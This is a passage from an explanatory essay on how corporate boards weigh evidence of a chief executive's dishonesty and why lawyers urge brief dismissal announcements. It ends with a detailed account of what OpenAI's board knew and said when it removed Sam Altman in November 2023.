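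The ten incidents are independent if, for an executive of a given character, one bad occasion does not make another more likely. If they are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the probability rises to about 87%. Stronger evidence raises the probability faster. Schauer and Zeckhauser start with a 2% probability of guilt and assume that a guilty person is ten times as likely to be accused as an innocent one. One accusation raises the probability to 17%, and three raise it to 95%.

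Suppose the board heard about all ten incidents from one informant, and there is a 1% chance this person would have reported all ten regardless of what happened, perhaps because of a grudge. If the executive is untrustworthy, the probability of ten bad reports is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.0160. If the executive is trustworthy, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0101. The combined ratio falls from about 58 to about 1.6, and the board should put the probability that the executive is untrustworthy at only 15%.

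Even if there is only a 1% chance that the person reporting the incidents has a grudge, a grudge is the likelier explanation for ten bad impressions out of ten, because even an untrustworthy executive would produce that record only about 0.6% of the time. The same ten incidents quickly become stronger evidence against the executive as they come from more people, provided that those people have not influenced one another.

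| Who reported the ten incidents | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the executive is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten completely reliable witnesses | 58 | 87% |
| Ten informants, each with a 1% chance of a grudge | 53 | 86% |
| Two such informants, with five incidents each | 19 | 67% |
| One such informant, with all ten incidents | 1.6 | 15% |

If the board asked its single informant for more examples, an eleventh bad report would lower the probability from 15% to about 13%. Suppose the board instead checks two of the ten stories with somebody else who was present, and an invented story would pass such a check only one time in ten. If both stories pass, the probability rises from 15% to about 77%, even though the board has not learned of any new incidents.

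A board can find it hard to tell how many independent sources it has. Three managers who have lunch together may all be repeating one manager's story. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that accusations tend to encourage further accusations, which makes each new one less informative. A director who receives a long written complaint, such as the memo that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to its board in 2023, needs to know where each claim came from.

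Directors and employees can also disagree after hearing the same evidence. Employees who have worked happily with the chief executive for years might start at 1% instead of 10%. Ten independent incidents would bring them to only 37%, so most of them would still think the board was probably wrong even if it told them everything.

### How a board can be wrong

In the calculation, all ten occasions looked bad. If the directors had dealt with the executive on twenty occasions, ten that looked bad and ten that looked fine, the good ones would exactly cancel the bad ones and the probability would still be 10%. Directors who remember only the ten bad occasions will think it is 87%.

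Suspicion makes this kind of error more likely. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, published in 1979, 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, read two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing. A director who has begun to distrust the chief executive may likewise read the next ambiguous email as support for that distrust. Suppose the board becomes suspicious after three incidents, and the chance that an occasion looks bad then rises to 0.7 for an untrustworthy executive and 0.6 for a trustworthy one. Ten bad occasions would then justify a probability of about 52% that the executive is untrustworthy.

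A director's feeling that the chief executive is lying is also weak evidence. Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without any aid or training. *In their own words*, a 2023 paper on victims of fraud, reports that these people were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They therefore mistook 39% of truths for lies, which gives an impression of lying a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or about 1.2. Such an impression would raise a 10% suspicion to 12%.

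Questioning someone in person may not help much in detecting lies. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers correctly identified about 40% of the guilty suspects and 71% of the innocent ones. The more confident interviewers tended to be more accurate, but the sample was small.

People in these studies tended to believe what they heard, so a board may well have missed more deception than it noticed. Brandt's directors used the better method of comparing what he had told different people, rather than relying on his manner.

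Complaints about chief executives are also common. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* guesses, without data, that a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any S&P 500 company who would anonymously call their chief executive manipulative. If this is roughly right, such complaints are very weak evidence about any particular executive. The post also quotes OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had removed Altman without a full inquiry and without letting him address their concerns. Toner said they kept their plans secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. They may have been right, but an executive's reply is one of the few ways a board can discover that it has misunderstood something.

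How sure a board needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Schauer and Zeckhauser suggest that even a 6% chance of serious misconduct could justify quietly rejecting an applicant for a job with great responsibility for other people. They would require a higher probability before dismissing someone already in the job, partly because a public dismissal damages that person's reputation. A board that is 67% sure might reasonably remove a chief executive who could do great harm, even though about a third of such removals would be mistakes.

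## Why do lawyers advise boards to say so little?

A board that is two-thirds sure its chief executive is untrustworthy may be right to remove them, but its lawyers will usually advise it not to publish the reasons. Most of what they advise against would be lawful. The law forbids a board from publishing a damaging accusation it knows to be false, misleading investors with a half-truth and, in some countries, identifying a whistleblower. Lawyers advise against saying more mostly because even an accurate statement can provoke a lawsuit, help the executive win one, or break a promise the company has made.

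### Defamation

According to a 2019 court brief by the American bookseller Barnes & Noble, someone suing for defamation in New York must show that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement of fact to a third party, without authorisation or privilege. They must also show that the defendant was at fault to some degree. In England and Ireland, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true, which is harder for a board that kept no notes.

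In July 2018 Barnes & Noble announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Demos Parneros, "for violations of the Company's policies", but did not name the policies. Parneros sued, arguing that readers would suspect sexual misconduct and that the announcement had made him almost unemployable. He sought about $70 million for defamation alone. In 2020 Judge Mary Kay Vyskocil dismissed the defamation claim because the announcement was substantially true: the board had dismissed him for what it considered policy violations. She reasoned that if the board had been wrong about him, his remedy lay in contract law. Otherwise, in her view, any public company that fired a director for cause could face a libel suit if the director disagreed, according to Publishers Weekly.

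A statement can also be too general to be proved false. After the clothing company American Apparel dismissed its founder, Dov Charney, in 2014, an investment firm involved with the company announced that it respected the board's decision, which followed an investigation. Charney sued the firm. In *Charney v. Standard General, L.P.* (2017), the California Court of Appeal ruled against him because the announcement named no conduct that anyone could prove or disprove. The court added that whether someone's conduct justifies dismissal is a matter of opinion, and opinions are not defamatory.

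The opinion defence has limits, because the US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) that calling someone a liar "in my opinion" can still imply facts that a court can test. A board is therefore fairly safe writing "we have lost confidence in him" but much less safe writing "we believe he is a liar". The OpenAI directors' phrase about Altman's candour fell between the two.

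Directors can speak more freely among themselves because common-interest privilege protects honest statements between people who share a legitimate interest in the subject. In *Liberman v. Gelstein* (1992), New York's highest court applied it to a conversation between two board members of a tenants' association about whether their landlord was bribing the police. The directors of the invented scanner company could tell one another, and probably the managers who needed to know, that they suspected Brandt of lying. They would lose the protection if they spoke out of malice or told people with no need to know, so it rarely covers a press release.

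The legal risk also depends on how well known the executive is. To win a defamation claim in the United States, a public figure, as Charney accepted he was, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In most states a private individual need only show that the speaker was careless. Directors of a famous company therefore have more legal freedom to explain themselves than Brandt's directors do, although far more people will read what they write. An honest board that has checked its facts is more likely to lose money defending a claim that fails than paying damages.

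### Having to prove the stated reason

An executive who sues for unpaid severance can challenge the reason the company gave for the dismissal. The company can sometimes rely on a different reason in court. In *Boston Deep Sea Fishing and Ice Co v Ansell* (1888), the English Court of Appeal let a company justify dismissing its managing director on the ground that he had taken a secret commission, which it discovered only after dismissing him. Many American courts take a similar view. But a contract that requires written notice of the grounds may limit the company to the grounds it gave, and a jury may distrust an employer whose account keeps changing.

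Barnes & Noble gave more reasons for dismissing Parneros after he sued. At first the company declined to say why it had dismissed him without severance (Fortune, 2018). When he sued in August, the board responded that it had dismissed him for sexual harassment, bullying and other policy violations, and called the suit an attempt to "extort money" (Barnes & Noble). In an October court filing, the company added that he had sabotaged a sale of the company. Parneros replied that its founder, Len Riggio, had invented reasons to fire him after the sale collapsed. A judge dismissed his defamation claim but let another claim go to trial, because the board had fired him days before he was due an equity award and might have done so to avoid paying it.

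A judge also ordered Barnes & Noble to pay half of Parneros's legal fees from the time it countersued him, according to Shelf Awareness' *B&N Ordered to Pay Half of Parneros's Legal Fees* (2019). The company had promised in his contract to cover his costs in legal proceedings.

A company that loses a case over a dismissal normally owes money, but very occasionally a court reinstates the chief executive. Skadden (2026), a law firm, lists a recent Delaware ruling that reinstated a wrongfully dismissed chief executive in a dispute over a $250 million earnout. An earnout is a payment that a company's former owners receive if the business meets targets after they sell it.

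This risk is small for a board that is willing to pay severance, because the board does not have to prove anything. It becomes serious when the board claims cause, and a board that publicly accuses an executive of dishonesty will find it awkward not to claim cause.

### Losing privilege over an investigation

Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court. A board that hires a law firm to investigate its chief executive wants a frank opinion that it won't later have to give to the executive's lawyers. The board can lose this protection by publishing too much of what the firm found.

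In 2015 Baylor University hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton to review how it had handled reports of sexual assault. The following May it published thirteen pages of findings and ten pages of recommendations. Ten women who were suing the university asked for the rest. In *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University* (2017), Judge Robert Pitman of the federal court for western Texas ruled that Baylor had given up attorney-client privilege over the entire investigation. He thought it unfair for the university to choose which details to release and keep the others secret. He let Baylor withhold the investigators' interview notes under a separate rule that protects material prepared for litigation. In 2020 the court ordered Baylor to hand over the lawyers' work product as well (Presnell on Privileges, *Major Decision*, 2020).

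Other judges have been more lenient. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, hired two law firms to investigate after a bribery scandal, and gave some facts to prosecutors and its auditor. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that it had not lost privilege. The law firm Haynes Boone interprets the decision as allowing a company to disclose an investigation's factual findings to a limited extent, as long as it withholds the lawyers' advice. The full court declined to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025). But a disclosure to prosecutors is narrower than a public report, and a board can't always choose which court will hear its case.

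A company can mention its lawyers without losing privilege over their advice. Barnes & Noble named the law firm that had advised its board on dismissing Parneros, and Judge Gabriel Gorenstein held that this did not waive privilege, because the company had not revealed the advice itself (McGuireWoods' *Privilege Issues In High-Profile Corporate Sexual Harassment Case*). But according to SDNY Blog, the same judge ruled that a clothing company had lost privilege over its lawyers' emails by sharing them with an outside public relations firm. A board runs the same risk if it asks its lawyers and its publicists to edit the same draft.

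Privilege protects communications with lawyers, but people who know the underlying facts can still describe them. The chair of the scanner company can describe a conversation with Brandt without waiving privilege, even if the chair has also described it to a lawyer. A board therefore runs little risk of waiving privilege when its examples come from its own members, and a greater risk when directors learned everything from a law firm's report.

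### Misleading investors

American securities law favours boards that say little. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had not told investors about a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened part of its business. The court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth, meaning a true statement that misleads because it leaves out necessary facts. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares.

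A board that gives one reason for a dismissal must therefore consider whether investors will think it is the only one. The problem is worse when the board's investigation is incomplete. McDonald's did not know the full story when it announced Easterbrook's dismissal. The SEC blamed Easterbrook, finding that he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that his concealment would affect what the company disclosed. A board that could easily have discovered what its chief executive concealed can't count on the SEC to reach the same conclusion.

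### Confidentiality and witnesses

Article 16 of the European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive requires organisations to get a whistleblower's explicit consent before revealing their identity to anyone other than the staff authorised to handle the report. There is an exception for certain investigations and court proceedings. The rule also covers details that could reveal who the whistleblower is, such as the story that would expose Brandt's head of engineering. American law requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but many other witnesses depend on whatever confidentiality the board has promised them.

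Such promises may not hold in court. The Texas Tribune reported that Baylor was worried about students who had no part in the case and wanted to stay anonymous, but Pitman ruled that the university could not withhold the names of the people Pepper Hamilton had interviewed. If an executive sues over a board's announcement, witnesses may also have to testify. A lawyer is therefore right to tell a board to keep witnesses out of the announcement, even where no statute requires it.

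### What a quiet exit buys

In a typical separation agreement, the company pays severance and the two sides agree on a public statement. The executive releases the company from all claims and promises not to criticise it. The executive's lawyer usually asks for a similar promise in return, so the company promises that its directors will not criticise the executive.

A non-disparagement clause restricts directors more than defamation law does, because truth is usually no defence to a breach of the clause. A director who accurately describes a lie that Brandt told may still break the company's promise and put the agreement at risk. But directors must still testify truthfully if a court summons them, and SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in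 internal investigations sign statements that threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without approval from the company's lawyers.

Timing makes boards more cautious. An American aged 40 or over has at least 21 days to consider an agreement that releases age-discrimination claims, and seven days after signing to change their mind. A listed company has only four business days to announce a departure. Unless the two sides negotiated beforehand, the company announces the departure while the executive can still refuse to sign, and its lawyers do not want the announcement to anger the executive into refusing.

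A board can use its reasons for dismissing a chief executive as leverage, but only until it publishes them. Charney claimed in a sworn statement that American Apparel's board gave him a choice in June 2014. If he resigned and signed over his voting rights, he would receive severance, a consultancy and a positive press release. If he refused, the board would dismiss him for cause and the notice listing its reasons would leak to the press. A director said instead that the board had offered him a choice between a paid consultancy and suspension during an investigation.

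In October 2020, after two years of litigation, Parneros and Barnes & Noble reached the usual settlement. They announced that they had "amicably settled all claims" on confidential terms, with no court finding of wrongdoing (Locus' *Barnes & Noble Legal News* (2020)). Such agreements suit the two parties who sign them, but employees and any company that later considers hiring the executive have no say in them and may never learn what happened.

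### One allegation, written four ways

Suppose Brandt's board has only the March conversation, in which he told the chair that a large customer had renewed its contract. It could publish a bare notice:

> The board has ended Mr Brandt's appointment as chief executive with immediate effect. The finance chief will take over until the board appoints a successor.

Brandt can't prove any of this false, and it reveals no legal advice or confidential information. The board will still owe him whatever his contract provides. The notice becomes dangerous only if someone adds a kind but false explanation of why he left.

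A general statement of lost confidence adds a short clause:

> The board has lost confidence in Mr Brandt and has ended his appointment as chief executive. The finance chief will take over until the board appoints a successor.

The added clause is true if the directors have lost confidence. Brandt could complain that it implies something worse, but the rulings against Parneros and Charney suggest he would probably lose in an American court. The clause is also consistent with paying him, because it does not accuse him of anything that would count as cause. The risk comes afterwards, when a reporter or an employee asks why and the chair answers, "Because he lied to us."

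The specific charge gives the same answer in writing:

> In March, Mr Brandt told the chair that a large customer had renewed its contract. He knew that this was false. The board has dismissed him for dishonesty.

Brandt now has something to sue over. The company would have to defend its statement about what he knew, but nobody took notes and he says the chair misheard him. He is probably a private figure, so he might only need to show that the board was careless. Shareholders may ask why the company is paying $1.2 million to a man it calls dishonest. The board has also revealed that a large customer had not renewed, which may breach that customer's contract and, if the company is listed, move its share price. Brandt no longer has much reason to sign an agreement that was meant to protect his reputation.

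Much of this danger comes from the second and third sentences. The board could keep the example and drop the accusation:

> In March, Mr Brandt told the chair that a large customer had renewed its contract, but it had not. The board no longer feels able to rely on what he tells it.

Brandt can still deny saying it, and the customer may still object. But the board no longer has to prove what he was thinking, and readers learn nearly as much. A careful lawyer might still reject this version in favor of the general statement. If so, the directors should ask which particular risk is the reason.

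### Is the caution excessive?

People are much more likely to blame a lawyer for approving a statement that leads to a lawsuit than for advising a silence that leads good engineers to resign. In *Advising Clients to Apologize* (1999), the law professor Jonathan Cohen similarly criticized lawyers for thinking about the liability an apology could create and neglecting the disputes it could prevent.

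As an invented example, suppose a specific statement about Brandt would raise the chance of a defamation suit from 5% to 25%, and such a suit would cost $1.5 million on average, including legal fees and any settlement. The statement then adds $300,000 in expected legal costs. If replacing an engineer costs $150,000, the statement is worth making if it would keep more than two engineers who would otherwise leave. A lawyer can estimate the legal cost from experience, but someone else has to estimate how many engineers the statement would keep. If nobody does, the board may in effect treat that number as zero.

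Hospitals offer some evidence that openness can reduce litigation. After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, as Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. The study compared claims before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the fall. More importantly, the hospitals were admitting their own mistakes, while a board that explains a dismissal is usually accusing someone else, who may sue over the explanation.

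Saying little did not keep Barnes & Noble from being sued either. Parneros sued within two months over the company's vague announcement, and by the end of October the company had published its detailed accusations anyway. Its lawyers could fairly argue that waiting helped. The $70 million claim failed because the announcement was vague, and the company made its detailed accusations in a court filing, where defamation law protects it much more than in a press release.

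A poorly explained dismissal can become expensive, as it did for Ireland's health service. On 24 November 2026 its board announced that it had removed Anne O'Connor after assessing her performance and leadership over almost eight months, according to The Dublin Channel's *HSE board removes chief executive after review*. A week later, after mediation, the board apologised to her over the "unfair" dismissal (McNally, 2026). It gave its reasons only the next day, according to The Irish Times' *HSE board finally reveals why it sacked its chief executive* (2026). O'Connor received €740,000. In *HSE board must explain why it paid Anne O'Connor such a big settlement*, Leahy (2026) considers her legal position weak and asks whether the board paid to end a political problem. If so, public pressure raised the price of the settlement above what a court would probably have awarded. But the board also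 had too little paperwork to support its decision, and a longer statement in November would not have changed that.

Scholars who study boards tend to want more disclosure. Gow, Larcker and Tayan argued in *Retired or Fired* (2017) that shareholders could learn a good deal about a board's oversight from the circumstances of a chief executive's departure, but that companies rarely state them explicitly. Lawyers who advise boards tend to stress that these decisions are hard to sum up in a public explanation. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) describes the choice between dismissal with and without cause as a nuanced one that reflects both the facts and the risk of litigation. A board that published all of that reasoning would tell the executive's lawyers how strong it thought its case was.

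The lawyers' case for saying little is strongest in the first few days, before the executive has signed a release and anyone has finished checking the evidence. It weakens once the executive has signed or sued, unless the company has by then promised not to disparage the executive. A board that expects to explain itself later therefore has to negotiate that right before it signs the severance agreement, and may have to pay more severance to get it.

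## What did OpenAI's board know in November 2023, and what did it say?

OpenAI's directors knew much more about Sam Altman in November 2023 than they told anyone, but they had checked little of it. They had a 52-page memo that accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying". They published one sentence about his lack of candour and told his colleagues hardly anything more over the next five days.

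Much of what the board members knew came out through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued Altman and the company in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. His lawyers wanted to show that Altman had escaped the control of the nonprofit's board, so they questioned the people who had tried to remove him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) in October 2025. He testified again in May 2026, before the jury, which also watched recorded testimony from Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer.

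### How the memo came about

After three directors left earlier in 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked there. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, were independent. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman, which was no longer the case after the three departures.

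Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his concerns, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported from the trial. Sutskever then talked with all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever wrote the memo in response. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

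Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. The memo survived and became an exhibit in Musk's case. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not seen when they questioned Sutskever.

The three independent directors made up only half of the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever was also Altman's main accuser. Directors may properly act on what they have seen themselves, but depending on his vote may have made the other three less inclined to test his evidence.

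### What the memo contained, and what nobody had checked

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said he included them to build up a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence". He testified at the trial that he had spent months gathering this material, according to ABC7 News, but he did not spend that time talking to the people it described.

One section concerned the deployment safety board, a committee that reviewed OpenAI's new models before release. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman misrepresented the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and its former top lawyer, on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed this review. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever, he said he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize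 that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did.

In another passage of the memo, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Toner may have had other sources for her disputed claim in 2024 that Y Combinator had fired Altman. But if she was relying on the memo, the information had passed through three people before it reached her.

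Sutskever also claimed in the memo that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. This claim, too, came from Murati. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not checked it with Brockman, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He gave the same answer about Diane Yoon, an OpenAI executive who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman and could have supported or corrected Murati's account of them. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but Sutskever did not know whether they had and had never discussed it with them.

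He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but as a reason to investigate further.

This testimony was damaging, and Eddy's questions were meant to produce it. Counting the memo's incidents would overstate its strength, because so many came from one person. But screenshots are better evidence than gossip because they show what people wrote at the time, even if Murati chose which ones to pass on. Sutskever also had some first-hand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety review episode, Sutskever said no.

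The directors could have spoken to Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon in an afternoon. But all three worked for Altman, and any of them might have told him. Because the directors thought they needed secrecy to remove Altman, they could not make the simplest checks on whether they should.

### What the directors announced on 17 November

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, waiting to attend a Formula One race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. This account is from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Hao drew on more than 300 interviews, including with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees.

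In an announcement published by OpenAI, the directors said they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman was not consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They said nothing else about his conduct and thanked him for his many contributions. They used more words to praise Murati, whom they made interim chief executive and called "exceptionally qualified". Readers could not have known that she had supplied most of the evidence against him.

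The weakest phrase in the announcement is probably "deliberative review process". The independent directors had certainly deliberated, but Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience "in board matters". Nobody had asked Altman for his side. An employee reading the phrase would have imagined something closer to an investigation, and would reasonably have expected findings.

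### Five days of demands for reasons

OpenAI's senior managers questioned the directors almost at once. The Wall Street Journal reported that week, citing people familiar with the executives, that the directors had described Altman as so deft that they could not give a specific example. If the executives' version is accurate, the directors' answer was strange, because they had a memo full of examples. They may have meant that no single example would convince anybody.

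On Saturday, 18 November, Lightcap sent staff the internal memo that ruled out malfeasance, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed in full. He wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that, after several conversations with the board, the managers could say "definitively" that the decision also had nothing to do with financial, business, safety or security practices. So the first account of the board's reasons that most employees read came from a manager who had played no part in the decision, and it mainly ruled reasons out. There is no sign that Lightcap knew that Sutskever's memo to the board included a remark of his about Y Combinator.

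According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

At another meeting, the managers warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible statement of a nonprofit director's duty, because a charity exists for its purpose and might serve it by closing. But employees wanted to know what Altman had done, and instead they heard that a director could accept the end of their company. Sutskever also testified that the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and that he was very unhappy about the idea.

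Murati soon moved to bring Altman back. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, but also that he had deceived her and set executives against one another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She may have wanted more reasons, despite having supplied so many, because she thought her complaints justified a serious talk with Altman and assumed that the directors had something worse. Toner gives a less kind explanation in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. She says Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that she herself would decide the outcome.

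The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear wrote publicly that he had asked about the board's reasoning before he accepted, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He promised an independent investigation and a report within thirty days. Journalists, citing unnamed sources, then reported that he was threatening to leave unless the directors gave him their reasons in writing. If those reports are right, even the chief executive the directors had chosen could not get a satisfactory account from them.

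Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, got no better explanation. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview on Monday, 20 November, that nobody had told him of anything Altman had done beyond a breakdown in communication. He testified in 2026 that Microsoft had sought clarity from the board while making contingency plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff, according to ABC7 News, and he denied demanding Altman's return. Microsoft had announced late on Sunday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, as Fortune (2023) reported, so OpenAI's employees knew they had somewhere else to work.

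By then employees were signing a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati, who signed first, and Sutskever. They complained that, despite many requests for specific facts, the directors had "never provided any written evidence". This may have been literally accurate, because the directors had apparently not shown the memo to the managers. But Murati and Sutskever knew that written evidence existed, because she had collected most of it and he had put it into the memo.

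Sutskever later testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

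### The examples that came out later

In her first interview about the events, with The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, Toner said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, according to Fortune (2023). Her more detailed account in May 2024 covered the launch of ChatGPT, Altman's ownership of the company's start-up fund and inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper criticising OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

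Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added detail in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. She had done dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Her book and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* both describe an episode from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. This is probably part of what Toner meant in 2024 by inaccurate information about safety processes.

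Outsiders had asked for an example like this without getting one. Altman made the statement to the directors themselves, they could compare it with a document, and publishing it would not have exposed a frightened employee. But if they had published it, he could have replied that he had been careless or badly briefed, and they would have had to explain why they kept him for nearly another year after catching him.

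Hagey also reports that, during the attempt to remove Toner, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing. This is close to what the invented chief executive Brandt did with his two directors and his pay plan, and it was just as easy to discover once the directors talked to each other. But it would have been an awkward reason to give in public. Sutskever thought that writing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and for a time he supported asking Toner to go. If the board had cited the episode, many people would have concluded that Toner had got rid of Altman before he could get rid of her.

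Some of this became sworn evidence at the 2026 trial. In testimony quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner cited Altman's dishonesty, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes", and concerns that two of his senior managers had brought to the board. She said she first heard of ChatGPT's release because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT launched, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of the launch. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

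McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior managers were telling the board. She said that Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. In the press accounts of her testimony, she is no more specific about dates or false statements than the announcement was.

Murati did name a false statement by Altman. She testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This appears to be the same episode that Sutskever had failed to check with Kwon. Hagey reports that Murati had checked it with Kwon herself. So Sutskever's memo may have been right about this, even though he didn't know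 whether it was.

| Example | Who reported it | How that person knew | Under oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner, Zilis | They were directors at the time | Yes |
| Altman wrongly said lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati | He said it to her | Yes |
| Altman gave two researchers conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | Sutskever | He was one of them | Yes |
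| Altman overstated a safety panel's approvals | Hagey | Interviews with insiders | No |
| Altman misreported McCauley's view of Toner | Hagey, and Toner in general terms | Interviews, and Toner's place on the board | Only Toner's general claim of "manipulation" |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Sutskever's memo, Toner | Sutskever heard it from Murati, who heard it from Lightcap | Sutskever swore only that he had heard it |

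Some of the distrust predated these episodes. According to Hao's book, after OpenAI made its first deal with Microsoft in 2019, some colleagues of Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by Sutskever, Amodei and others. Farrow and Marantz called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

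Even these longer accounts describe no single decisive act. Transformer's *Book Review* concludes that Hagey's and Hao's books together settle why the board acted, and that they describe a man with a habit of deception who was careful never to leave "a fully-smoking gun". Someone who trusts Altman could reply that there was no smoking gun, which is why directors, reporters and Musk's lawyers did not find one in years of searching.

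### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board appointed a committee of Taylor and Summers to review the dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm started on 8 December 2023, read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. It finished in March 2024.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's report in fewer than 500 words. It did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Outsiders therefore have WilmerHale's conclusions, as released by OpenAI's committee, but none of the evidence for them.

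According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, and that their announcement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. They had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors and customers. They acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, and did not foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

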